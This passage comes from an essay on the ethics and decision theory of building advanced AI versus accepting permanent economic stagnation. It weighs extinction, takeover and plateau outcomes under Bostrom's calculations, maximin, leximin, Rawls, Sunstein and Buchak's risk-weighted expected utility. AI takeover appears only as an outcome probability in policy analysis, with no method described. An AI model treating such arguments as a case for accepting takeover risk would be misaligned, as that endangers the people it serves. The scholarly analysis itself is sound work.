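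The 97% also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's equations without discounting is to wait until the risk falls to about 19%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes a little over nine years. In his more elaborate models, the best policy is usually to move quickly towards the capability and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress.

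This calculation doesn't depend on stagnation. If the economy grew by 2% a year forever without advanced AI, most people alive today would still be dead within several decades. Jones's plateau arrives too slowly to affect them much. They stand to lose a cure for ageing, and the argument's strength depends on whether AI is the only way to get one. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough by other means could justify a much longer delay. If ordinary medicine gave people the same 1,400 years at the same quality of life, the acceptable risk would drop to zero.

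Bostrom says he leaves out the interests of people who might exist in the future, as well as what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, simulated worlds and the moral status of digital minds. He also says his results do not by themselves support any policy, because nobody controls the timing of AI and a badly run pause could do harm.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom is unimpressed by these disclaimers and accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. In his view, readers will remember that a 95% risk can be worth taking, while Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Haggstrom thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first.

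He also objects that the model measures people's well-being and mostly leaves out their preferences. He guesses that the average person would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. He has no survey to support this, but a calculation of life expectancy still doesn't show what people would agree to. Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

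Other critics add that people want their children to outlive them and the world to go on. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but finds that it roughly cancels out, because old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. But this covers only living relatives. Including a wish that humanity should continue would make people less willing to gamble, because a plateau fulfils that wish and extinction does not. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

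Defenders of the person-affecting view reply that most people behave as if they cared mainly about the living. They have fewer children than their parents did, and their governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. But someone can care less about future people and still mind a great deal if there are none. Bostrom has said that he would not endorse the view all things considered, and that he studies it as one part of a more complicated ethics.

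### The case for a stationary society

Some economists deny that a society needs economic growth to be good. Jackson (2018), in *The Post-Growth Challenge*, blames much of the recent instability in rich countries on their refusal to accept slow growth. After the oil crises of the 1970s, he argues, governments kept growth going with cheap credit and looser financial rules. Firms and households took on more debt until the financial system broke down in 2008. In his view, rising inequality and political instability came from pursuing growth when conditions no longer favoured it, and a society that planned for low growth could avoid them.

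Jackson's history is a warning about growth financed by debt. It provides less evidence about a plateau, because the world economy was still growing by about 2.5% a year at the end of the period he studied.

Burgess, Carrico and colleagues (2021), in *Prepare developed democracies for long-run economic slowdowns*, examine what would have to change. If the economy grows, a government can run a deficit and still reduce its debt relative to national income. Without growth, it would have to run a surplus to do so. Investment would on average only replace what wears out, so ordinary households could no longer expect modest savings to compound into a pension. Workers would have to support the old more directly, through taxes.

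Inequality is harder to manage. In a formula that the economist Thomas Piketty made well known, the share of national income that goes to owners of capital tends towards

r × s / g

where r is the return on capital, s the share of income that people save after replacing worn-out equipment, and g the growth rate. With a return of 5% and saving of 10%, owners receive 25% of income if growth is 2%. If growth fell to 0.5% and nothing else changed, they would receive all of it. In practice saving tends to fall along with growth, and Burgess and colleagues do not regard rising inequality as inevitable. It returned to its earlier peak in the English-speaking rich countries as growth slowed, but stayed much lower in most of the others, which generally tax and redistribute more.

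Japan and Italy are the closest examples of a plateau. Their economies have grown by less than 1% a year on average for two decades or more, and both countries have built up public debts larger than their national incomes. Only 4% of young Japanese workers were unemployed in 2019, while youth unemployment in Italy has been around 30% since the early 1980s. Suicide among men rose markedly during Japan's slow decades but not during Italy's. Both countries remained democracies, which counts against the idea that institutions collapse soon after growth stops. But they could still trade with growing countries and use inventions made there, and neither has been stagnant for longer than a generation or so.

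Burgess and colleagues recommend a "guided civic revival". Governments would entrench fair elections and the separation of powers, spend more on public education and reduce inequality, while citizens rebuilt the associations that bring different groups together. They concede that institutions can probably withstand only so much loss of public trust. Their proposals concern this century, and over a plateau lasting thousands of years, each new generation would have to maintain the reforms.

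### Conflict, poverty and suffering

The pessimistic view of a plateau starts from the same research. Burgess and colleagues cite studies that link slower growth and economic shocks to lower trust, weaker support for democratic institutions and more conflict. This partly supports Thiel's fear that politics turns hostile when people can gain only at others' expense, a danger Bostrom also lists among the possible side effects of an AI pause. But much of the evidence comes from recessions, when people lose income they were counting on, so it may not apply to people born on a plateau, who would never have expected to be richer than their parents.

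Less than 1% of the world's population lived in a democracy in the early nineteenth century, compared with about 55% in 2021, and nearly all of that increase happened while incomes were rising. Burgess and colleagues see evidence that growth helps democracy and that democracy helps growth, so one cannot tell from this history how much democracy would survive without growth.

Poverty need not last as long as the plateau. Poor countries can grow for generations by adopting technology that rich countries already have, and Burgess and colleagues cite a survey in which most economists expected low-income countries to grow at their twentieth-century pace. Once poor countries had adopted that technology, the people still in poverty could gain only if others accepted less. A society could redistribute, but supporters of redistribution would have to keep winning that political fight without the help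 of a growing economy.

Diseases that medicine had not learned to cure would remain. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In a plateau with ten billion people living to 80, about 125 million would die each year, mostly from the illnesses of old age.

Counting animals could make a plateau look even worse. If people kept killing about 80 billion farmed land animals a year, roughly today's number, they would kill eight quadrillion over 100,000 years, or 640 for every human life. Greaves mentions philosophers who conclude that humanity's early extinction would be good because of how humans affect other species, even if one simply adds up everyone's welfare. Ord's definition leaves room for this concern. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explains that he does not think only humans count. But people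 would not have to keep farming animals as they do now just because technology had stagnated. They already know how to live on plants, and tastes and laws can change without new inventions.

Some people doubt that even human lives are good on balance, and the answer depends on how much weight suffering gets. In a footnote, MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve 4 to 10 times the weight of good things such as happiness. If every hour of a life is either happy or miserable, with equal intensity, the life is worth living when misery takes up less than 20% of the time at a weight of 4, or less than about 9% at a weight of 10.

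People judge their own lives more favourably. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People deciding on the patients' behalf expected them to give up more. The patients' wish to keep living may partly reflect fear of death, so the study cannot prove that their lives were good, but it suggests that outsiders underrate lives that look hard.

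Pessimism about present lives doesn't automatically favour building advanced AI. A civilization that spread through the galaxy could cause suffering on a far larger scale, whereas a plateau would confine it to one planet.

### What the comparison depends on

How much the loss of future people matters depends on population ethics. Greaves observes that if the value of an outcome is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, it follows naturally that extinction is enormously bad. This is much less clear on person-affecting views. The same is true of a plateau, because nearly all of the loss would consist of people who would never exist.

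For someone who does add up total welfare, how bad a plateau would be depends almost entirely on whether it is permanent. Suppose humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years. A plateau that lasted 10,000 years before growth resumed would use up about 0.001% of that time, and people would also face some risk of extinction during it. A plateau with a 50% chance of never ending would eliminate about half of the expected value. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they make extinction less likely. Someone who holds this view therefore has strong reasons to oppose a ban that can never be lifted, but may have equally strong reasons to support a long pause.

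The quality of life on the plateau matters most to anyone who compares the total value of each outcome. If lives are good on balance, every additional century makes the plateau better than extinction by a wider margin, even if it remains far worse than a future in which humanity settles space. If lives are bad on balance, a stable plateau is worse than both extinction and a plateau that soon collapses.

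## What maximin says when extinction is compared with a plateau

Suppose that extinction is worth 0, a plateau 10 and a flourishing future 100. As long as abstaining from advanced AI can lead only to a plateau, maximin favours abstaining, because it ranks options only by the value of their worst outcomes. It would still favour abstaining if flourishing were worth a trillion or the plateau only 0.001. The longtermist argument that a plateau loses nearly as much as extinction therefore makes no difference under maximin, though it would under minimax regret, which compares losses.

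### When abstaining can also end in extinction

People on a plateau could still die out from another cause. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have an operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but each day without it carries a small risk of death, and those risks add up.

If there is any chance of extinction on the plateau, even one in a billion, the worst outcomes tie at 0 and maximin cannot rank the two options.

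Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst if those are equal too. The economist Harsanyi (1975) notes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that the philosopher John Rawls favoured a similar tie-break for comparing societies. It compares the worst-off person in each society, then the second-worst-off, and so on. The second-worst outcome is 100 with AI and 10 without it, so leximin favours AI.

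That verdict is fragile. The table shows what happens as people add outcomes to the lists or describe them differently.

| Change | Build advanced AI | Abstain | Leximin favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction possible either way | 0, 100 | 0, 10 | AI |
| AI may also leave people alive but powerless (5) | 0, 5, 100 | 0, 10 | Abstaining |
| Abstaining may also lead to lasting decline (3) | 0, 5, 100 | 0, 3, 10 | AI |
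| First row again, with two kinds of extinction by AI | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 10 | Abstaining |

The middle two rows add real possibilities, and one might expect a rule to respond to them, though not by reversing its verdict each time. The last row only splits extinction by AI into two entries, one for machines that take over and one for terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen. The split adds no information about the world, but leximin now favours abstaining. Counting each value only once doesn't help much, because the two entries could differ slightly in value. If a few people survived the takeover for a decade, that outcome might be worth 0.1 instead of 0, and the second-worst outcome of building AI would still be far below 10.

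A more careful method is to list the possible states of the world and give both options a value in each. Suppose AI is either controllable or not, another catastrophe is either coming or not, and controllable AI would prevent that catastrophe.

| State of the world | Build advanced AI | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| AI controllable, no other catastrophe | 100 | 10 |
| AI controllable, other catastrophe coming | 100 | 0 |
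| AI uncontrollable, no other catastrophe | 0 | 10 |
| AI uncontrollable, other catastrophe coming | 0 | 0 |

Each option leads to extinction in two of the four states. The next-worst outcome is 100 for building AI and 10 for abstaining, so leximin favours building AI. But if controllable AI could not prevent the other catastrophe, building AI would lead to extinction in three states and leximin would favour abstaining.

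The result still depends on how finely one divides the states. If one divides uncontrollable AI into two kinds, the table has six rows. Building AI leads to extinction in four of them and abstaining does so in three, so leximin favours abstaining.

In effect, leximin counts the rows that contain extinction. If all rows were equally likely, this would mean choosing the option with the lower chance of extinction, a sensible policy for anyone who puts survival first. But dividing the possibilities into equally likely rows requires estimating probabilities, and maximin was appealing because it avoided doing so.

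### Leaving out unlikely outcomes

Remote possibilities can cause ties, which some philosophers avoid by leaving those possibilities out. Hopster lists several versions from writing on precaution. Stephen Gardiner wants to consider only "realistic" outcomes, Henry Shue has an "anti-paranoia requirement", and Carter and Peterson borrow the legal principle that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

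Maximin favours abstaining again if extinction by AI is likely enough to count but extinction on the plateau is not. Whether this holds depends on the cutoff and the length of the plateau. At a risk of 0.1% per century, the low end of MacAskill's range, the risk of extinction is 0.2% on a 200-year plateau and 9.5% on a 10,000-year one. His figures imply a risk of AI takeover of about 9% if somebody builds transformative AI. With a cutoff of 1%, the takeover counts, while extinction on the plateau counts only if the plateau is long. With a cutoff of 10%, neither counts, and maximin favours AI because 100 is better than 10.

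Splitting outcomes causes trouble here too. Suppose the risk of extinction on a plateau is 1.5%, with nuclear war, pathogens and everything else contributing 0.5% each. Each cause falls below a cutoff of 1%, but together they exceed it. Adding up all the ways to reach extinction before applying the cutoff solves this, but the cutoff remains arbitrary. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak makes a similar complaint about precautionary rules that apply only to "serious" harms, because they call for drastic measures against a harm just over the threshold and none against one just under it.

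A cutoff also requires some knowledge of probabilities. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024) remarks in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged it very unlikely. Leaving out unlikely outcomes prevents a one-in-a-billion risk from deciding the matter, but it requires the probability estimates that maximin was supposed to avoid.

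If a future can be worse than extinction, it replaces extinction as the worst outcome. Suppose AI could let a small group enslave everyone else permanently, and this is worth −50. Maximin then favours abstaining, even if people on a plateau might die out. If only a plateau could lead to such a future, maximin would favour AI, and if both could, the options would tie again. MacAskill thinks AI could make a set of values last forever, while the cultures of a stagnant world would keep changing. This suggests that permanent tyranny is more of a danger with AI.

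### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi objects that maximin gives absurd advice in everyday life. In his example, someone in New York can take either a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent job in Chicago, but to take the Chicago job she must fly there the next day. The plane might crash, so under maximin she must stay, no matter how unlikely a crash is or how much she wants the better job. Someone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. Harsanyi considers it extremely irrational to let a very unlikely event determine a decision completely. He thinks maximin gives reasonable advice only when it roughly agrees with maximizing expected utility, which is the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

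For simplicity, Harsanyi assumes that a person who stays in New York has no chance of dying in the near future. Without that assumption, either job could end in death, so maximin would not favor one over the other. In practice, the rule would often be useless rather than overcautious. The same problem arises if people on a plateau can also die out.

Harsanyi's example is persuasive partly because plane crashes are rare. If death is worth 0, the New York job 90 and the Chicago job 100, expected utility favours flying when the risk of a crash is below 10%. If one plane in five crashed, it would favour staying in New York. The objection therefore shows that maximin is a bad general rule, but not that abstaining from AI would be a mistake, since someone could reject maximin and still think that the risk from AI is too high.

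### Rawls's conditions

Rawls agreed that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide" to choices under uncertainty. He used it for one special problem. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines people who must agree on the basic principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. They do not know whether they will be rich or poor, or what talents they will have. He argues that they would choose as if an enemy were going to assign them their place, because their situation has three features that make maximin reasonable:

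- They have no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
- They care little, if at all, about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

He took these features from the economist William Fellner, and wrote that they work best in combination.

Gardiner proposed in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) that environmental policy should take precautions against the worst case if all three of Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic. Sunstein quotes an example in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and another brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, the extra $50 is not worth the risk.

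Gardiner thought that climate change met the conditions. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilizing emissions, though large, seemed manageable. He also applied the rule to genetically modified crops, an example that Sunstein now considers badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle doesn't capture people's intuitions even about the standard environmental cases, and that a handful of practices from navigation do better.

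The condition that probabilities are unreliable seems to hold for AI. If somebody builds transformative AI, the chance of a takeover is about 9% on MacAskill's figures and about 44% on Lifland's. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a sound basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years.

Some economists reply that a probability is always available. Milton Friedman thought one could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to strangers or strange noises. It doesn't follow that dogs never face real uncertainty, or that people should act on probabilities inferred from their choices.

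However, unreliable probabilities matter only if they affect the decision. With the values 0, 10 and 100, AI has the higher expected value as long as the risk of extinction is below 90%, so MacAskill and Lifland would reach the same verdict despite their disagreement. The difference between 9% and 44% would change the decision if the plateau were worth between 56 and 91. Sunstein calls this kind of reasoning breakeven analysis, and recommends it when people know only the range in which a quantity lies.

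Extinction clearly meets Rawls's condition about intolerable outcomes. But Rawls also assumed that the cautious choice guarantees something better, and only a short plateau comes close to guaranteeing survival.

### Whether a plateau is an acceptable minimum

The remaining condition, that people care little about gains above the minimum, is the hardest to settle. Rawls argues that people who were sure of equal basic liberties and fair institutions would not gamble them for more wealth. His account of what each generation owes the next also suggests that people could accept a plateau. Each generation must do its fair share to create the conditions for just institutions, but "beyond this more cannot be required". A just society that stopped growing would therefore not wrong its descendants by leaving them no richer.

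This limit concerns the sacrifices that others may demand, so it does not settle how much people may want something for themselves. A generation might owe its grandchildren no further growth and still care a great deal about a cure for cancer. Rawls's limit also applies only once just institutions are possible, and a plateau could begin before poor countries have reached that point. A plateau might protect the basic liberties if Burgess and colleagues are right that reforms could keep democracy working, but not if Thiel is right that politics turns autocratic without growth.

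The answer also varies from person to person. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have more reason to want superintelligence soon than people who are healthy and content. A healthy young person in a rich country might find a plateau perfectly acceptable, while someone dying of a disease that AI might cure could care about little except outcomes better than a plateau. Longtermists who add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live cannot meet the condition, since they think flourishing could be worth a billion times as much as a plateau.

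Rawls discusses an example in which maximin fails when the gains are this large. One option yields either 0 or n, and the other yields either 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second option, because its worst outcome, 1/n, is better than 0. If n is a million, following the rule means giving up a possible million for a guaranteed millionth. Rawls grants that this choice eventually becomes irrational as n grows, but he replies that such extreme choices cannot arise when people design the basic institutions of a society. That reply does not apply to AI, where the possible gain may be enormous compared with the guaranteed minimum.

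The condition therefore holds for people who would be content with life on a plateau and attach little value to what AI might add, but not for people who hope for much longer lives, an end to serious disease or a civilization that spreads through the galaxy. Maximin itself cannot determine which group is right.

### Sunstein's limited defence

Sunstein also describes a risk that Gardiner's principle is trivial. If people care little about the gains they give up, everyone will agree to avoid the catastrophe. Anyone would pay $1, for example, to remove an unknown chance of disaster. But in real disputes, precautions require large sacrifices. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The useful question is whether maximin makes sense when following it means giving up a lot.

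Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule generally a terrible idea for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off. He allows for exceptions, but in two of them ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also recommend eliminating the worst outcome, either because it is fairly likely or because it is extremely bad. Maximin adds to cost-benefit analysis mainly when nobody can assign probabilities.

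For such cases, he suggests asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad ones, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. His example is a choice between an option that yields −5 to 10 and one that yields −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first. That choice may be right if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but if the difference is trivial, people should not give up 5 points in the best case to gain 1 in the worst.

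If the plateau is worth 10, the test counts against using maximin for AI, because abstaining improves the worst outcome by 10 and lowers the best by 90. If the plateau were worth 80, maximin would look much more reasonable, because abstaining would improve the worst outcome by 80 and lower the best by only 20. Both calculations assume that people on a plateau are safe from extinction.

Sunstein also points out that a society faces many dangers at once. If it spent whatever was necessary to remove one possible catastrophe of unknown probability, it might have nothing left for others that were 90% likely. He takes some support from experiments in which people chose how to distribute income. Most preferred the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum over either the highest average alone or the best possible result for the poorest. An AI policy of this kind would first secure survival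 and a decent life, and then pursue the largest gains. It would rule out a reckless race to build AI. It would include a permanent ban only if a ban would secure that minimum and nothing else would.

Near the end of his essay, Sunstein says it is reasonable to take strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that this may lead to too many precautions. But he also notes that uncertainty can shrink as people learn more, which may justify delaying a decision. That supports pausing AI development more than it supports renouncing AI forever, because a society that will never build AI has no use for what it learns about building it safely.

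### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

One can be cautious without looking only at the worst case. In Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a cautious person gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant but still takes good ones into account. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this attitude justifies precaution better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does.

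For an option with two possible outcomes, the calculation is

value = worst + p^k × (best − worst)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and k measures caution. With a k of 1, this is ordinary expected utility. With a higher k, the better outcome counts for less. As k rises without limit, the value approaches that of the worst outcome, and the theory turns into maximin.

Suppose that AI has an 80% chance of leading to flourishing and a 20% chance of causing extinction. With a k of 2, building AI has a value of 0.8² × 100, or 64, compared with 80 under ordinary expected utility. Abstaining guarantees 10, so a person this cautious would still favor building AI by a wide margin.

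To make abstaining the better choice, k would have to satisfy

0.8^k × 100 < 10

which requires a k above about 10.3. Buchak thinks k can reasonably be about 2.5 at most. At that level, a person gives the worse half of possible outcomes nearly five times as much weight as the better half, and AI still has a value of 57. At 10.3, the worse half would get more than 1,200 times as much weight. Buchak considers maximin itself unreasonable, because it gives no weight at all to the chance of doing well.

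Buchak developed this argument for climate policy, where it does recommend precaution. In her example, letting industry pollute freely carries a 5% risk of a catastrophe worth −10,000 to future people, while strict limits reduce the risk to 1%. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, future people get 500 with free pollution and 0 with limits. Expected utility narrowly favours free pollution, but a person with a k of 2.5 prefers the limits. Caution has the opposite result in the AI example because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. Flourishing is 90 points better than the plateau and extinction is only 10 points worse, whereas the loss from the climate catastrophe is 20 times the benefit of free pollution.

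She also argues that people who choose on behalf of strangers should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a carpool driver who discovers broken seatbelts should fix them even if it makes him late, and should not assume that his passengers would accept the danger. But even on this principle, with a k of 2.5, AI is the better choice if the plateau is worth 10.

The formula for several outcomes avoids the problem that makes leximin unstable. Splitting extinction into two kinds changes nothing, because only their total probability matters. Adding a future in which people are powerless, which reversed the decision under leximin, has only a modest effect here. If half of the 20% risk of extinction is replaced by a risk of such a future, worth 5, the value of AI rises from 64 to about 65.

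### Caution and extinction

Risk-weighting can also favour hastening extinction over preventing it. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it*, Pettigrew (2022) compares giving money to a charity that reduces the risk of extinction with giving it to one that works towards a peaceful end for humanity. Expected utility favours the first charity, but he finds that a person with a k of 1.5 should choose the second. He considers this a moderate level of risk aversion, at which a person would prefer a guaranteed 72 to an 80% chance of 100.

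The result depends on the possibility of a future worse than extinction. Pettigrew assigns a probability of one in ten million to a billion years in which most people live in misery, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy, and one in 100,000 to an equally long period of great happiness. The happy future is a hundred times as likely, but with a k of 1.5 the miserable one gets nearly five times as much weight. By making extinction more likely, the second charity lowers the chance of both futures. If the miserable future were impossible, extinction would be the worst outcome and a cautious person would favour preventing it. Pettigrew leaves open whether the conclusion is true or shows that something is wrong with the longtermist assumptions he started from.

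The same mechanism could reverse the verdict on AI. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of leading to flourishing, a 19% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of producing a future worth −5,000. AI's expected utility is then 30, still more than the plateau's 10. With a k of 2, AI's value falls to about −36, and abstaining is better. Unlike under maximin, the result depends on how likely the terrible future is. A one-in-a-million chance of it would make almost no difference.

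Buchak's principle about strangers is harder to apply to extinction, because the choice determines which people will exist. Pettigrew observes that each of his futures contains a different population, so it is unclear whose attitudes to risk should count. He also rejects her default as too strict, since a one-in-a-million chance that someone is extremely cautious should not decide the matter. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) discusses the related claim that respect for cautious future people weakens the case for preventing extinction, because survival carries risks of its own.

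### If flourishing is worth only a little more

These calculations all assume that flourishing is worth ten times as much as a plateau. Someone who thinks that extra wealth and longer life soon lose their value might put the plateau at 80 or even 95. The table shows the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person should accept in each case, if abstaining is certain to lead to a plateau.

| Value of plateau (flourishing = 100) | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 2.5 |
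|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 78% | 68% | 60% |
| 50 | 50% | 37% | 29% | 24% |
| 80 | 20% | 14% | 11% | 9% |
| 95 | 5.0% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

With a plateau worth 10, a person should build AI at both MacAskill's 9% and Lifland's 44%, whichever of these values of k they use. With a plateau worth 95, they should abstain at both. The plateau's value affects the decision more than the degree of caution does. Moving from the first row to the last lowers the acceptable risk at least 18-fold, while moving from a k of 1 to a k of 2.5 lowers it at most about 2.5-fold.

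Bostrom's comparison of lifespans shows how sharply the value of extra years would have to diminish to make the acceptable risk much lower. If every year counts equally, a remaining life of 40 years is worth about 3% of one that lasts 1,400. Bostrom also considers people for whom each additional year is worth less than the one before, noting that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. With the curvature he takes from health economics research, the 40 years are worth about 7% of the 1,400. In a simple choice between launching now and never launching, the acceptable risk then falls only from 97% to 93%. If the 40 years were worth 70% of the 1,400, the acceptable risk would be 30%, or 16% with a k of 2.

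Anyone who makes both adjustments risks counting the same caution twice. A person might rate the 1,400 years lower because the extra centuries would add less to their life, or because they dislike gambling with the years they have. The first reason belongs in the value of the outcome and the second in k.

For longtermists who value every future life equally, additional lives do not diminish in value. If a permanent plateau is worth a billionth of the best future and AI has an 80% chance of achieving that future, they would prefer abstaining only if k exceeded 92, which would make them almost pure followers of maximin.

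The risk of extinction on the plateau matters most when a plateau is nearly as good as flourishing. Suppose the plateau is worth 80 and carries an 8.1% risk of extinction, which follows from a 1% risk per century and MacAskill's mixture of long and short plateaus. Its expected utility is then about 74, less than the 80 for AI with a 20% risk. With a k of 2, the plateau's value falls to about 68 and AI's to 64, so a cautious person would still narrowly prefer to abstain.
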